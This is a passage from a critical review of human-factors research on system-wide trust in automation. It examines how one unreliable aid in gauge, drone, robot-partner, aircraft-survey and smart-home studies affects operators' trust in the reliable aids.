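These operators knew their plant far better than most participants in trust experiments know their aids. Participants in Jieun Lee's replication completed an average of 9.7 training sessions and had to score above 80% over four runs before the main experiment. The operators also controlled the simulation themselves, so a misjudgement lost milk or shut the plant down. The design is therefore well suited to studying how trust recovers and when people take over from the automation.

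Jieun Lee points out, however, that participants in the simulation knew they were safe and that their score would bring no bonus or penalty, whereas professional operators cannot ignore small errors. Participants in that replication were also all men from one university, which limits how far their ratings generalize to other operators.

The plant allows few comparisons between components, which is a larger problem for studying how trust spreads. A pump and a valve differ in appearance, function and cause of failure all at once, unlike the rows of matching gauges in later cockpit experiments. Two identical pumps with separate controllers would have made a better test. If a fault in one pump lowered trust in the other even after operators learned that the controllers were unrelated, the pumps' matching appearance would be the more likely explanation.

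## Simulator experiments with cockpit gauges and drones

From 2009, Stephen Rice and various co-authors ran experiments that, unlike the pasteurisation plant, had several aids that looked alike and did the same job. Participants watched a set of gauges for failures. Each gauge had its own aid, which recommended an answer that participants could agree with or ignore.

### From two gauges to eight

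Keller and Rice began with two gauges and a tracking task. Rice and colleagues later reported that the aids in that experiment were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. But the unreliable aid made up half the system, so a low opinion of the equipment as a whole was roughly accurate. The tracking task also took attention that participants might have used to judge the two aids separately. The sample was small and came from one university.

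Rice and Geels addressed some of these problems in 2010. They used four gauges, only one of which had an unreliable aid, and dropped the tracking task. They also switched from false alarms to misses to see whether trust would still spread when the faulty aid's errors were silent, and according to Rice and colleagues, it did.

Rice and Geels also varied how much information and feedback participants received. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) describes one such experiment, with four gauges and aids that were right 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved overall performance, but how often participants agreed with the aids still suggested a "largely" system-wide strategy, even though such feedback makes lasting doubts about the good aids hard to justify.

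The first two experiments differed in the number of gauges, the workload and the type of error, so comparing them can't show how much each one matters. But distrust spread in both, so this doesn't require a second task, false alarms, or half the system to be faulty.

Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, used eight gauges and a larger sample. Seven of the aids never made a mistake. The eighth was right either 100% or 70% of the time, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. The condition with eight perfect aids was the baseline for detecting whether a faulty aid lowered trust in the others. Rice and colleagues report that trust still spread, even though only one of the eight aids was faulty.

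In these experiments, the spread of distrust directly reduces the number of correct answers, because a participant who disagrees with a perfect aid is always wrong. Lopez and colleagues describe a similar effect in a flight simulation by Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), in which people who used system-wide trust performed worse with every subsystem, including the reliable ones.

### Lower trust is not the same as equal trust

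Summaries of these experiments often confuse the strong claim that people treated all the aids alike with the weaker claim that they trusted the good aids somewhat less. Rice and colleagues define system-wide trust as judging an aid by the reliability of the whole system, then restate it as a loss of trust in the other aids when one is unreliable. Elsewhere in the paper, they make a stronger claim than either, that operators who find one aid unreliable treat all the others as unreliable. Lopez and colleagues are more careful, and say that people also lose trust in the reliable aids, but less than in the faulty one.

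In the eight-gauge system, averaging lowers trust in each perfect aid by only 3.75 percentage points, but it leads operators to overestimate the faulty aid by 26.25 points.

An experimenter who wants to know whether people treat the aids alike should look mainly at the faulty aid. If participants agree with it almost as readily as with its neighbours and fail to catch its errors, they are probably averaging their trust across the aids. If they are very wary of the faulty aid and slightly wary of the rest, they can tell the aids apart, but some distrust has spread.

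A large drop in trust in the seven perfect aids would be evidence against averaging. If people expected those aids to be right only 90% of the time, the drop would be more than twice what averaging predicts. Something else would have to explain it, such as a bad feeling about the whole panel or a belief that all the aids share a fault.

### Why false alarms spread more than misses

Tunstall and colleagues found that false alarms and misses from one faulty gauge both reduced trust in the seven perfect gauges, but false alarms reduced it more. After false alarms, participants were less willing to act on the other gauges' alarms, and less willing to leave things alone when those gauges were silent.

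One likely reason is that people notice false alarms more. An alarm draws attention to the gauge, and an operator who finds nothing wrong there knows that the aid has failed. A miss produces no signal, so an operator who trusts the aid may never discover it. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found that people supervising three automated displays failed to detect misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. An unnoticed error can't lower trust in the aid that made it or in neighbouring aids.

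Ross found a similar difference in how people react to a single aid. Participants agreed with the aid's next recommendation 80% of the time after a false alarm, compared with 95% after a miss. That recommendation was always correct by design, so participants rejected good advice more often after false alarms. This result doesn't measure the spread of distrust, but it suggests that false alarms create more distrust that could spread. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) likewise note in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* that false alarms have caused more trouble than misses in alerting systems.

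Another explanation is based on the idea that people trust an aid's alarms and its silences separately. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* proposes that an error affects behaviour through trust only when the operator faces an obvious choice and depending on the aid carries some risk. An alarm forces a choice, whereas silence usually doesn't. Misses might therefore make an operator watch one gauge more closely without making them trust the equipment less, which would leave little distrust to spread.

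Tunstall and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. If false alarms damaged only trust in alarms, they should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should do more harm to reliance. Perhaps an operator who is tired of false alarms starts reading every gauge directly. The operator would then ignore the aids whether or not they sounded an alarm, and both measures would fall.

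Laboratory tasks may also understate how much more false alarms matter than misses in practice. For a 70% reliable aid to make only misses, faults must be present in at least 30% of checks, but faults on real equipment are usually much rarer. If a gauge fails once in a thousand checks, its aid can miss at most one fault but could raise hundreds of false alarms.

### Pairs of human and robot partners

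Ross compared mixed and equal pairs of partners, presented as humans or robots. Even the good partners made some mistakes, so trust in them could rise as well as fall.

Ross first ran a pilot experiment to choose the reliabilities, in which 140 people did the video search task either alone or with an aid that was right between 75% and 99% of the time. People working alone were right about 82% of the time, so Ross made the poor partner 75% reliable, worse than an unaided person, and the good partner 95% reliable.

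The main experiment had 329 participants, including a control group that received no recommendations. Each person watched two video feeds side by side for ten minutes. Each feed had 60 clips and its own partner. A good partner made three mistakes and a poor one made fifteen. Ross told participants that they could accept or ignore the recommendations, but did not tell them how reliable the partners were.

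The human partners were fictional. Ross told participants that these partners were students who had already done the task, and showed photographs made by combining many faces. Other participants saw pictures of two robots, which were either the same type or different in colour and shape. Ross expected trust to spread least between the humans, because people would see them as individuals, and most between the matching robots.

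Participants could tell good partners from poor ones, but their trust ratings for the two differed by only 0.82 points when a good partner was paired with a poor one, compared with 1.48 points when partners of the same quality were paired.

The table shows how much each rating changed when the partner had a different reliability instead of the same one, and what two simple theories predict. Under full averaging, participants give both partners the rating halfway between good and poor. Under the pooling formula, with moderately similar partners (κ = 10) and 60 observations of each, only a seventh of the difference carries over. Both theories predict that the good partner loses as much trust as the poor one gains.

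| Kind of partner | Actual change for the good partner | Actual change for the poor partner | Predicted change under full averaging | Predicted change under pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed humans | +0.56 | +0.90 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Robots of different types | −0.70 | +0.44 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Robots of the same type | −0.58 | +0.04 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| All kinds together | −0.23 | +0.44 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

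Across all three kinds of good partner, the average loss of trust was about a third of what averaging predicts and almost exactly what pooling predicts. However, each kind followed a different pattern.

Robots of different types came closest to full averaging. Trust in the good robot fell by most of the predicted amount, and trust in the poor one rose by about half of it. The two ended up only 0.49 points apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Ross warns that in real use a good machine could hide a poor one's mistakes in this way.

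With robots of the same type, only distrust spread. The good robot lost trust while the poor one gained almost none, which neither averaging nor pooling can explain. The result would fit better if people developed a bad feeling about the robots, or if they took one robot's mistakes as a sign of a fault in both but its successes as little evidence about the other.

When the partners were supposedly human, both received higher ratings in mixed pairs, as if the good partner benefited from contrast and the poor one from contagion. Only the poor partner's gain was statistically significant, although Ross describes both gains as real.

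Ross's groups were small, so the details of these patterns may not replicate. The evidence is strongest for the difference between good humans, who gained trust beside a poor partner, and good robots, which lost it. Judging by Ross's reported means and standard deviations, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. But Ross had not predicted the difference, so a new experiment would need to confirm it.

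The good robots lost two to three times as much trust as pooling predicts. This may still be rational, because the prediction assumes participants knew whether each of the 60 recommendations was right. Some clips were hard, so participants probably missed some of the good robot's successes and some of the poor robot's mistakes. If they had only 20 clear observations, pooling would transfer one third of the difference instead of one seventh, and the result for same-type robots was close to one third.

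### What people did with the advice

Participants' behaviour was more uniform than their ratings. Whatever kind of partner they thought they had, they agreed with good partners less often when the other partner was poor. The drop was 0.32 standard deviations for supposed humans, 0.21 for different robots and 0.31 for matching ones, though only the drop for all three kinds combined was clearly larger than chance. Participants said they trusted a good human more when the other one was poor, but they agreed with that human less.

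Agreement is a poor test of whether people treat two aids alike, because it can differ without any difference in trust. Someone who ignored both partners and answered only from the clips would usually be right, so they would agree more often with a partner who was right 95% of the time than with one who was right 75% of the time. Participants in mixed pairs agreed with good partners 83% of the time and with poor ones 77% of the time, but this gap may not mean that they told the partners apart. Comparing agreement with the same good partner in mixed and equal pairs avoids this problem, because the partner's accuracy stays the same.

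After an obvious mistake, participants were also less likely to accept the next recommendation from a supposedly human partner than from a robot. Ross had expected the opposite, and suggests that a simple mistake looks like carelessness in a person but a glitch in a robot. This analysis covers only the poor partners, because a programming error spoiled the data for the good ones.

Ross found no difference in workload between the groups with good, poor and mixed partners. Participants with mixed partners might have reported more effort if they had been struggling to keep track of which partner was reliable. Ross takes the result as a sign that participants kept examining the clips themselves however good their partners were, which would limit how much any change in trust could affect their answers.

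### Drones and divided attention

Because gauges are simple, Walliser and colleagues switched to four simulated drones to test whether trust would also spread in more realistic tasks. Other researchers followed with tasks in which people supervised several displays or vehicles at once.

Foroughi and colleagues had 96 participants supervise three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time, under both high and low workload. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention roughly equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. They were about equally good at catching failures on each display, though they caught fewer when workload was high. The researchers conclude that people use system-wide trust by default.

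This result is better evidence that people treat aids alike than that a bad aid lowers trust in good ones. Participants apparently didn't watch the worst display more than the best, even though it was wrong six times as often and anyone who knew this would have had good reason to. But all of them saw the same mix of reliabilities, so the experiment can't show whether they would have watched the best display less if the others had been equally good.

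Equal attention also has explanations that don't involve trust. People may scan all three displays in order because that is easier than deciding where to look next, even if they know which one is least reliable. To separate habit from trust, an experimenter could ask participants to estimate each display's reliability and see whether those who gave accurate estimates still divided their attention equally.

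Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, comes closer to testing the pull-down effect. Participants monitored two drones on their way to target locations while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson compared unreliable drones that were right 60% and 90% of the time, and compared false alarms with misses. The low-reliability drone led participants to trust and use a perfectly reliable drone less.

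If participants had averaged the two drones' reliability, they would have expected the perfect drone to be right 80% of the time when paired with the 60% drone and 95% of the time when paired with the 90% drone. A difference much smaller than these 15 points would suggest that people partly distinguished between the drones. The comparison may also understate how much distrust spread, since even the 90% drone made mistakes that could have lowered trust in the perfect one.

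Jackson's result shows that distrust can still spread when operators have another demanding task, as it did in Keller and Rice's original experiment. It is weaker evidence of how people would behave after months with the same equipment. Practice and expertise may matter a great deal. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones.

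## Surveys about imagined failures

Starting in 2014, Rice and several co-authors used short stories in online surveys to study how airline passengers react to a failure. Passengers can't see what the autopilot is doing or inspect the landing gear, so they rarely get to watch the good aids succeed, as participants in the simulators could.

Respondents imagine a four-hour flight. In one version, an alarm sounds and oxygen masks fall from above the seats. The pilot then announces that the automation that operates the masks has failed and that there is no emergency. A control group reads about the same flight without the failure. Everyone then rates their trust in the automation that operates the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screens, on a scale from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust).

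### How far trust fell

In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid (2014) gave this story to 98 people from European countries. Rice and colleagues later gave it, word for word, to 94 Americans. They also gave another 120 Americans a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. Those respondents rated the warning light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes.

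The table gives two results for each survey. The main effect measures how much the failure lowered trust averaged over all five devices. The interaction measures how much the drop differed from device to device. Both are given as partial eta squared, a share of variation from 0 to 1 that sets aside the variation other factors explain.

| Survey | Respondents | Main effect of the failure | Interaction of failure and device |
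|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and colleagues, flight | 98 Europeans | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Rice and colleagues, flight | 94 Americans | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Rice and colleagues, rental car | 120 Americans | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The large interactions in the American surveys mean that the failed device lost much more trust than the others. In the European survey, the interaction was small enough to be due to chance, and Winter and colleagues report that most of the other devices lost nearly as much trust as the masks.

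The main effect alone can't prove that distrust spread, because the average includes the failed device. If trust in the masks fell by three points and nothing else changed, the average would fall by 0.6. But comparing the two effects gives a rough estimate of the spread. Suppose people's ratings of different devices correlate at about 0.5, which is plausible for such similar questions, and the four working devices all lost the same amount of trust. Rice and colleagues' test statistics then imply that each lost about a quarter as much trust as the failed device, in both the aircraft and the car. With a correlation of 0.4 or 0.6, the share would be between a fifth and a third.

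The American respondents therefore distinguished clearly between the broken device and the rest, and their results fit only the loose definition of system-wide trust. The Europeans came closer to the literal definition, but their average trust fell by only about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 among the Americans, after the same story and on the same scale. Rice and colleagues call the effect robust, and its existence may be, but its size and its pattern across devices differed a great deal between samples.

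Winter and colleagues also found that, across both groups, people rated all five devices almost equally, from the landing gear to the video screens. Perhaps respondents had a single opinion of the whole aircraft. But hurried respondents who ticked the same box five times would produce the same pattern, and a researcher could mistake it for system-wide trust.

### What predicts the loss

In the American surveys, negative feelings about failing devices were the only useful predictor of lost trust in the working devices. They predicted lost trust in the failed device almost as well, accounting for 16% of the variation for the oxygen masks and 15% for the fuel light. These feelings may therefore reflect how strongly people react to failures in general, rather than a special tendency to extend blame to working devices.

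These surveys may not measure a reaction to the failure. Rice and colleagues calculated each person's loss of trust by subtracting their rating after the failure from the control group's average. That average is the same for everyone, so all the variation in "lost trust" comes from the ratings after the failure. Someone who already distrusted machines before reading the story would appear to have lost a lot of trust, and would probably also report disliking it when machines fail. Running the same analysis on the control group would help settle this. If negative feelings predicted trust equally well among people who hadn't read about a failure, they would not help explain contagion.

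Rice and colleagues also conclude that the spread occurs regardless of gender, age, income and the other characteristics they measured. These analyses covered only the people who read about a failure, 49 for the flight and 61 for the car. With groups that small, researchers can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.35 to 0.4 or more, so they could easily have missed moderate effects of age or experience.

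### From machines to people and back

Mehta and Rice extended the oxygen-mask survey to cover trust in five people: the pilot, the co-pilot, a flight attendant, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. Unlike the earlier surveys, theirs also repeated the main analysis without the masks. The failure still accounted for 18% of the variation in trust, compared with 21% with the masks included, so most of the effect did not depend on trust in the masks themselves.

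Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, then tested whether a human's error affects trust in automation. They asked 199 Americans and 201 Indians to imagine a flight on which the aircraft suddenly starts to descend. The pilot announces that he made an error and will correct it, and that there is no emergency. Respondents rated their trust in the same five people and five devices. The pilot's mistake accounted for 21% of the variation in trust, or 19% when ratings of the pilot were excluded.

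The next table compares the two surveys. Each figure is the correlation between reading about the failure and trust in the people or devices that had not failed. A more negative figure means the failure lowered trust more consistently.

| What failed | Respondents | Trust in the other devices | Trust in the other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | Americans | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Oxygen masks | Indians | −0.35 | −0.32 |
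| Pilot | Americans | −0.48 | −0.55 |
| Pilot | Indians | −0.26 | −0.36 |

A failure by either a machine or a person lowered trust in both machines and people. In every row, though, trust fell slightly more for the kind that had failed. The gaps are small, but in both surveys the size of the drop differed reliably between people and machines.

People may extend their distrust of one individual to others when they see them as a team, which could explain why the pilot survey seems to conflict with Ross's simulator study. In that study, a poor partner did not lower trust in partners presented as human. Ross described the human partners as separate students who had each done the task alone, whereas a cabin crew works for one employer and has to cooperate.

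### Similarity or working connection

Two explanations fit the pattern in the table. People may come to distrust whatever resembles the thing that failed, or whatever works closely with it. The co-pilot both resembles the pilot and works closely with the pilot, so a drop in trust in the co-pilot can't show which explanation is right.

Other pairs can separate the effect of resemblance from that of a working connection. A flight attendant is human like the pilot but does a separate job, while the autopilot is a machine that does part of the pilot's job. The pilot's mistake should hurt trust in the attendant more if resemblance matters most, and trust in the autopilot more if the working connection matters most. The oxygen masks allow a similar comparison, since the maintenance manager is responsible for them but does not resemble them, whereas the video screens are also cabin devices but play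 no part in supplying oxygen.

Mehta and Rice, and later Mehta and colleagues, averaged the people into one score and the devices into another for their main tests of whether the loss of trust spread, which hides differences among individual people and devices. Researchers could learn more by asking respondents to rate how similar each person or device is to the one that failed and how closely the two work together, then testing which rating better predicts the loss of trust. They would need both ratings to separate the two effects, because things that work together often seem alike.

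### Why a pilot's mistake did not help the machines

Mehta and colleagues consider their most important finding to be that the pilot's mistake did not raise trust in automation. A contrast effect would have made the devices look better beside a fallible human. The researchers take the absence of this effect to mean that passengers are not ready for more automated aircraft.

That conclusion goes further than the data. Respondents were not choosing between a human and an automated pilot, and someone could trust the autopilot less on this flight while still preferring automated aircraft in general. The pilot also sets and supervises the autopilot, so an error by either is a reason to worry about the other's performance. A passenger who feels the aircraft drop may also suspect a technical fault despite the pilot's explanation.

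The comparison group is a further problem in both surveys. Its members read about an uneventful flight, while the other participants read about falling masks or an unexpected descent, so the difference in trust could come from the failure or from imagining a frightening flight. A third group that read about severe turbulence, in which nobody made a mistake and nothing broke, could separate these explanations. If their trust in the landing gear fell as much, the cause would be fear rather than distrust spreading from a failure.

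Feelings did closely track the drop in trust. Among Americans who read about the pilot's mistake, the link between the mistake and trust in the devices shrank from −0.48 to −0.03 once Mehta and colleagues held feelings constant. Like the mediation analysis by Mehta and Rice, this result can't show that the feeling came first. It also fits the turbulence explanation as well as it fits contagion, since both involve an unpleasant feeling.

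### Differences between countries

In both surveys, Americans reacted more strongly than Indians. On a scale from −3 to +3, American respondents' feelings fell from 1.16 in the control group to −1.30 after the oxygen-mask failure, while Indian respondents' feelings fell from 1.03 to −0.51. The researchers attribute the difference to culture, arguing that people in collectivist societies, which emphasise the group over the individual, learn to trust more readily and so lose less trust after a failure.

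This explanation fits only half of the results. Mehta and Rice found that Americans trusted the airline less than Indians did after the failure, but more when nothing went wrong. A general readiness to trust should have raised the Indian ratings in both cases. Americans might use the ends of rating scales more, but that wouldn't explain why the correlations were also stronger among Americans, because stretching everybody's answers by the same amount leaves correlations unchanged. Indian respondents' answers may have varied more for reasons unrelated to the story, such as how carefully they read it or how often they had flown. Both surveys recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and accepted people who had never been on a plane.

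### Whether the loss of trust is reasonable

Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" to assume that the failed device is related to the others. But a broken oxygen-mask system might be a sign of poor maintenance, which could affect the other devices too.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong that sign could be. Suppose one aircraft in twenty is badly maintained, and every device on it fails ten times as often as on a well-maintained aircraft. After the masks drop by mistake, a passenger should raise the probability of bad maintenance from 5% to about 34%. The estimated risk of a landing-gear fault then nearly triples, but if the risk on a well-maintained aircraft is one in a million flights, the estimate rises only from about 1.5 to 4.1 in a million.

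A passenger therefore has good reason to rate the landing gear lower when comparing this aircraft with others, but almost no reason to do so when judging only whether the wheels will come down. The questionnaires used the word "trust" without specifying which judgment to make, so a one-point drop could be a sensible comparison between aircraft or an overreaction about whether the wheels will come down.

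The survey about the pilot's mistake is a harder test of the maintenance explanation. An accidental descent is poor evidence that anyone neglected the oxygen masks or the landing gear, yet average trust in the devices fell. Some of that drop may reflect lower trust in the autopilot and the flaps, which the pilot operates. Respondents might also have concluded that the airline is careless about everything, from training to repairs. Researchers could test this by telling respondents that a passenger had pulled the masks down. If respondents were judging the airline, their trust in the landing gear should hardly change.

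### Ratings without choices

Rice and colleagues expect behaviour to match their survey results, because researchers first observed system-wide trust in how people used gauges. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the surveys and the simulator studies measure the same thing.

Atchley, Barr and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in systems*, argue that research on trust, including work on contagion, still contains many inconsistencies. They list 17 questions that researchers need to answer to understand how people form trust in systems, and warn that current research may otherwise be wasted. They organise their review using Hoff and Bashir's model, which distinguishes learned trust (based on experience with a system), situational trust (dependent on the circumstances) and dispositional trust (a person's general tendency to trust).

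On that division, the simulator experiments mainly concern learned trust, since participants see each aid succeed or fail many times. Survey respondents never see a device work, so their ratings can reflect only what they already believed about aircraft, how they feel about machines and how alarming the story was. Lower trust in both settings is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, and the surveys can't show whether distrust would fade as the other devices proved reliable.

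Passengers also have few ways to act on distrust. They can't switch off the autopilot or lower the landing gear themselves. Winter and colleagues suggest that they might choose another airline next time, but passengers who give a low rating on a questionnaire may not do so if it means a higher fare or a worse schedule.

The rental-car story would be easier to turn into a behavioural experiment, because drivers control most of the devices they rated. Researchers could give people a false low-fuel warning in a driving simulator and record whether they stop using cruise control or look over their shoulder instead of at the backup camera. They could also test a fuel light that stays dark as the tank empties, since both stories in the surveys involved false alarms. A miss that leaves the driver stranded might damage trust more than one that a participant monitoring gauges in a laboratory never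 notices.

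## Experiments that tried to contain the spread

Two of the explanations for contagion suggest remedies. If operators doubt a good aid because they don't know its record, designers can show them the record. If they doubt it because it resembles a faulty one, designers can make the aids look or sound different. Researchers have tried both, and one team also tested whether distrust spreads at all among experienced pilots.

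### Showing operators each aid's record

Walliser and colleagues tried the first remedy with four simulated drones. Shaw, who worked on that study, later described a similar experiment. Some participants learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response, while others got neither.

Without the information, people with one bad drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. With it, they rated the bad drone lower than the others. But Walliser and colleagues found that even when participants had the information, a bad drone led them to rate the other drones as less trustworthy, check labels more often, look at the photographs for longer and give fewer correct answers.

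Information helped people tell the drones apart, but it didn't fully restore their trust in the good ones. This is hard to explain as a sensible inference. The experimenters told participants that three of the drones were always right, and anyone who believed this had no reason to trust those drones less when the fourth made mistakes. Some students may not have believed the figures. They may also have checked the photographs because it took so little time. Experimenters could separate these explanations by asking participants how many of a good drone's next 100 labels they expect to be right. Someone who answers 100 and still looks at every photograph is checking for some reason other than doubt about that drone.

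### Changing how the aids look

Gestalt psychology studies how people perceive separate items as groups, for example when they look alike or sit close together. Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), in *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation*, applied this idea to a flight simulation in which participants also had a second task. The participants still used system-wide trust.

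Kluck and colleagues (2018) drew on the same idea, according to Lopez and colleagues. Half of their participants supervised four drones that looked alike, and the other half supervised four that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust ratings and compliance indicated system-wide trust in both groups.

Visible differences don't prevent the spread, although they might still reduce it. The result counts against the idea that people group aids only by appearance, but it is consistent with people inferring that the aids share a fault. Colour and wing shape don't affect how well a drone's software recognises targets, so an operator who suspects a software fault has good reason to ignore them. A better test would tell operators that identical-looking drones run different companies' software and that different-looking drones run the same software.

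People's perception of how similar the aids are may matter more than the aids' appearance. *System-Wide Trust: the Impact of an Error in a Multi-component System* (2022) extended Mehta and colleagues' survey about a pilot's mistake. It measured how similar people thought six crew members and six automated devices were, and how closely related they thought their functions were. Both measures predicted how much trust differed between people who read about an error and people who didn't. But the two measures overlapped heavily, so the survey can't show whether distrust spreads through similarity or through related functions. Each respondent also read only one version of the story, so the researchers couldn't measure how much trust any individual lost.

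Robot swarms are an extreme case, because each robot coordinates its movements with its nearest neighbours. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study that varied how degraded a swarm's robots were. Participants were less willing to rely on a more degraded swarm, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets it found. Participants judged the whole swarm, so the study can't show whether they lost trust in the robots that still worked. Some loss of trust in those robots would be reasonable, though, because they depend on the broken ones.

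### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues gave the components different voices so that people would perceive them as separate individuals. Earlier research had found that people can tell several voices apart even when they come from the same device.

The 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms to a given brightness. They could move a slider themselves or leave the job to a voice assistant, with no time pressure and no penalty for mistakes. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms. The others had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. After each trial, the assistants reported aloud whether they had set the lights correctly in the rooms they had handled.

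The automation in all four rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it worked only 60% of the time in the living room and still worked perfectly in the other three rooms. The table shows average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how often participants used the automation in each block.

| Voices and room | Trust, first block | Trust, second block | Use, first block | Use, second block |
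|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell reliably only in the faulty room. The three-point drop in the other rooms was small enough to be due to chance. With one voice, trust in the faulty room fell by 26 points, but trust in the other rooms rose by 19.

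Lopez and colleagues interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with changes in trust in all four. This fits their loose definition, but trust in the reliable rooms rose, so the result is a contrast effect rather than a pull-down. Their abstract mentions only "trust changes for every component", which readers could easily take to mean that trust fell everywhere.

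People who heard one voice also judged the rooms separately. By the end, they rated the good rooms 44 points above the faulty one, compared with 18 points among people who heard four voices. The single voice therefore worked better for helping operators tell good aids from bad ones. Its users' trust in the good rooms was also better calibrated, since those rooms never failed.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that humanlike aids might encourage contrast, citing Ross, who found that people trusted a good human partner more when they also had a poor one. But Ross's participants believed they were working with two separate people. If seeing separate individuals produces contrast, four assistants should have produced more contrast than one.

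### Contrast or practice

Trust in the good rooms may also have risen because people became more familiar with them. Participants used the automation for about a third of the tasks in the first block, so they had seen it set each room correctly only about four times before their first rating. In the second block, participants with one voice saw it succeed about 24 more times in each good room.

Lopez and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but prefer their own, because ratings of the good rooms changed when another room became unreliable. But the fault appeared at the start of the longer second block, so every participant gained experience and encountered the fault over the same period. The study needed comparison groups whose rooms all kept working for the full 60 trials. The next table uses three invented final trust ratings for those groups to show how the conclusion depends on the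 rating they would have given.

| Final trust in the good rooms if no room had failed | Conclusion with one voice | Conclusion with four voices |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Contrast of 20 points | Pull-down of 3 points |
| 55 | Contrast of 10 points | Pull-down of 13 points |
| 65 | No spread | Pull-down of 23 points |

In the last row, the remedy has made things worse, because distrust spreads among people with four voices and not among people with one.

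Practice alone can't explain why the two groups differed. People with four voices also saw about 17 more successes in each good room, yet their trust didn't rise. Distrust of the living room may have cancelled the gain from practice. Alternatively, participants may have judged the single assistant honest because it reported its failures in the living room, which gave them more reason to believe it when it reported success elsewhere. The three assistants in the good rooms had no failures to report.

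The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on how people used the automation. But use in the good rooms rose from 34% to 51% in the one-voice group, while it barely changed in the four-voice group. With only 41 people per group and large differences between individuals, the study could have missed a real effect.

Lopez and colleagues argue that participants used the automation to a similar extent, so unequal experience with it can't explain the difference in trust. But on average, people with one voice saw about 40% more successes in the good rooms during the second block, which weakens this argument. They may have used the automation more because they trusted it more, or come to trust it more because they used it.

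### Thirteen fighter pilots

Lyons and colleagues (2024) tested experienced operators in *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* According to PsyPost, thirteen current and retired fighter pilots, with experience on aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, flew six scenarios in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each, they monitored four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable drone, and in the other two every drone worked perfectly.

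The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, but this had no significant effect on trust. But if trust didn't spread between similar drones, there was no spread for these differences to prevent. Lyons told PsyPost that the scenario may also have given pilots too little reason to care about the differences.

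Thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate pull-down. In a simple comparison of each pilot's trust with and without a bad drone, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average drop only if it was at least about 0.85 standard deviations. It would have missed a drop of 0.5 standard deviations about 60% of the time, and a drop of 0.3, roughly the largest Ross found in agreement with good partners, more than 80% of the time. Observing each pilot with 24 drones makes that pilot's average more precise but doesn't show how much other pilots would differ.

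The study is better evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one, because even if the measured difference had been exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction.

The study also can't show that expertise protected the pilots, because no students flew the same scenarios for comparison. The task may also have helped, because pilots had to compare the four drones to choose one for the strike, whereas people watching gauges can respond to each aid without ranking it against the others. Researchers could test this by asking half of a group of students to choose the most reliable aid after each block. Lyons told PsyPost that the findings need replication with other people and in other fields.

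### Why plant and cockpit studies disagree

The plant and gauge studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference explains their conflicting results. The table adds the smart-home and fighter-pilot studies, which combine the same features differently.

| Study | Experience with the aids | Other demands | How the aids differed | Trust in the good aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
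| Pasteurisation plants | Several sessions | Running the rest of the plant | Different jobs | No drop found |
| First gauge study | Short | A tracking task | Different gauges, same job | Fell |
| Later gauge studies | Short | No tracking task | Different gauges, same job | Fell |
| Smart home | Less than an hour | None | Different rooms, one voice or four | Rose with one voice, little change with four |
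| Fighter pilots | Six scenarios | A simulated combat mission | Similar drones, some with different names and suggested capabilities | No significant drop |

Workload alone can't explain the conflicting results. Distrust spread in the gauge studies with and without a tracking task, but the fighter pilots, who had a demanding mission, showed no significant spread. Foroughi and colleagues varied workload but gave everyone the same mix of aids, so their experiment can't show whether workload changes how far distrust spreads.

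A related explanation is decisional freedom, or how freely people can decide when and how to use the automation. Lopez and colleagues report that a 2020 review by Lopez and Pak found that studies supporting system-wide trust usually gave participants little of this freedom, by imposing time limits, a hard main task or a second task. By contrast, operators in the plants could switch to manual control, and participants in the smart home could do every task by hand at their own pace.

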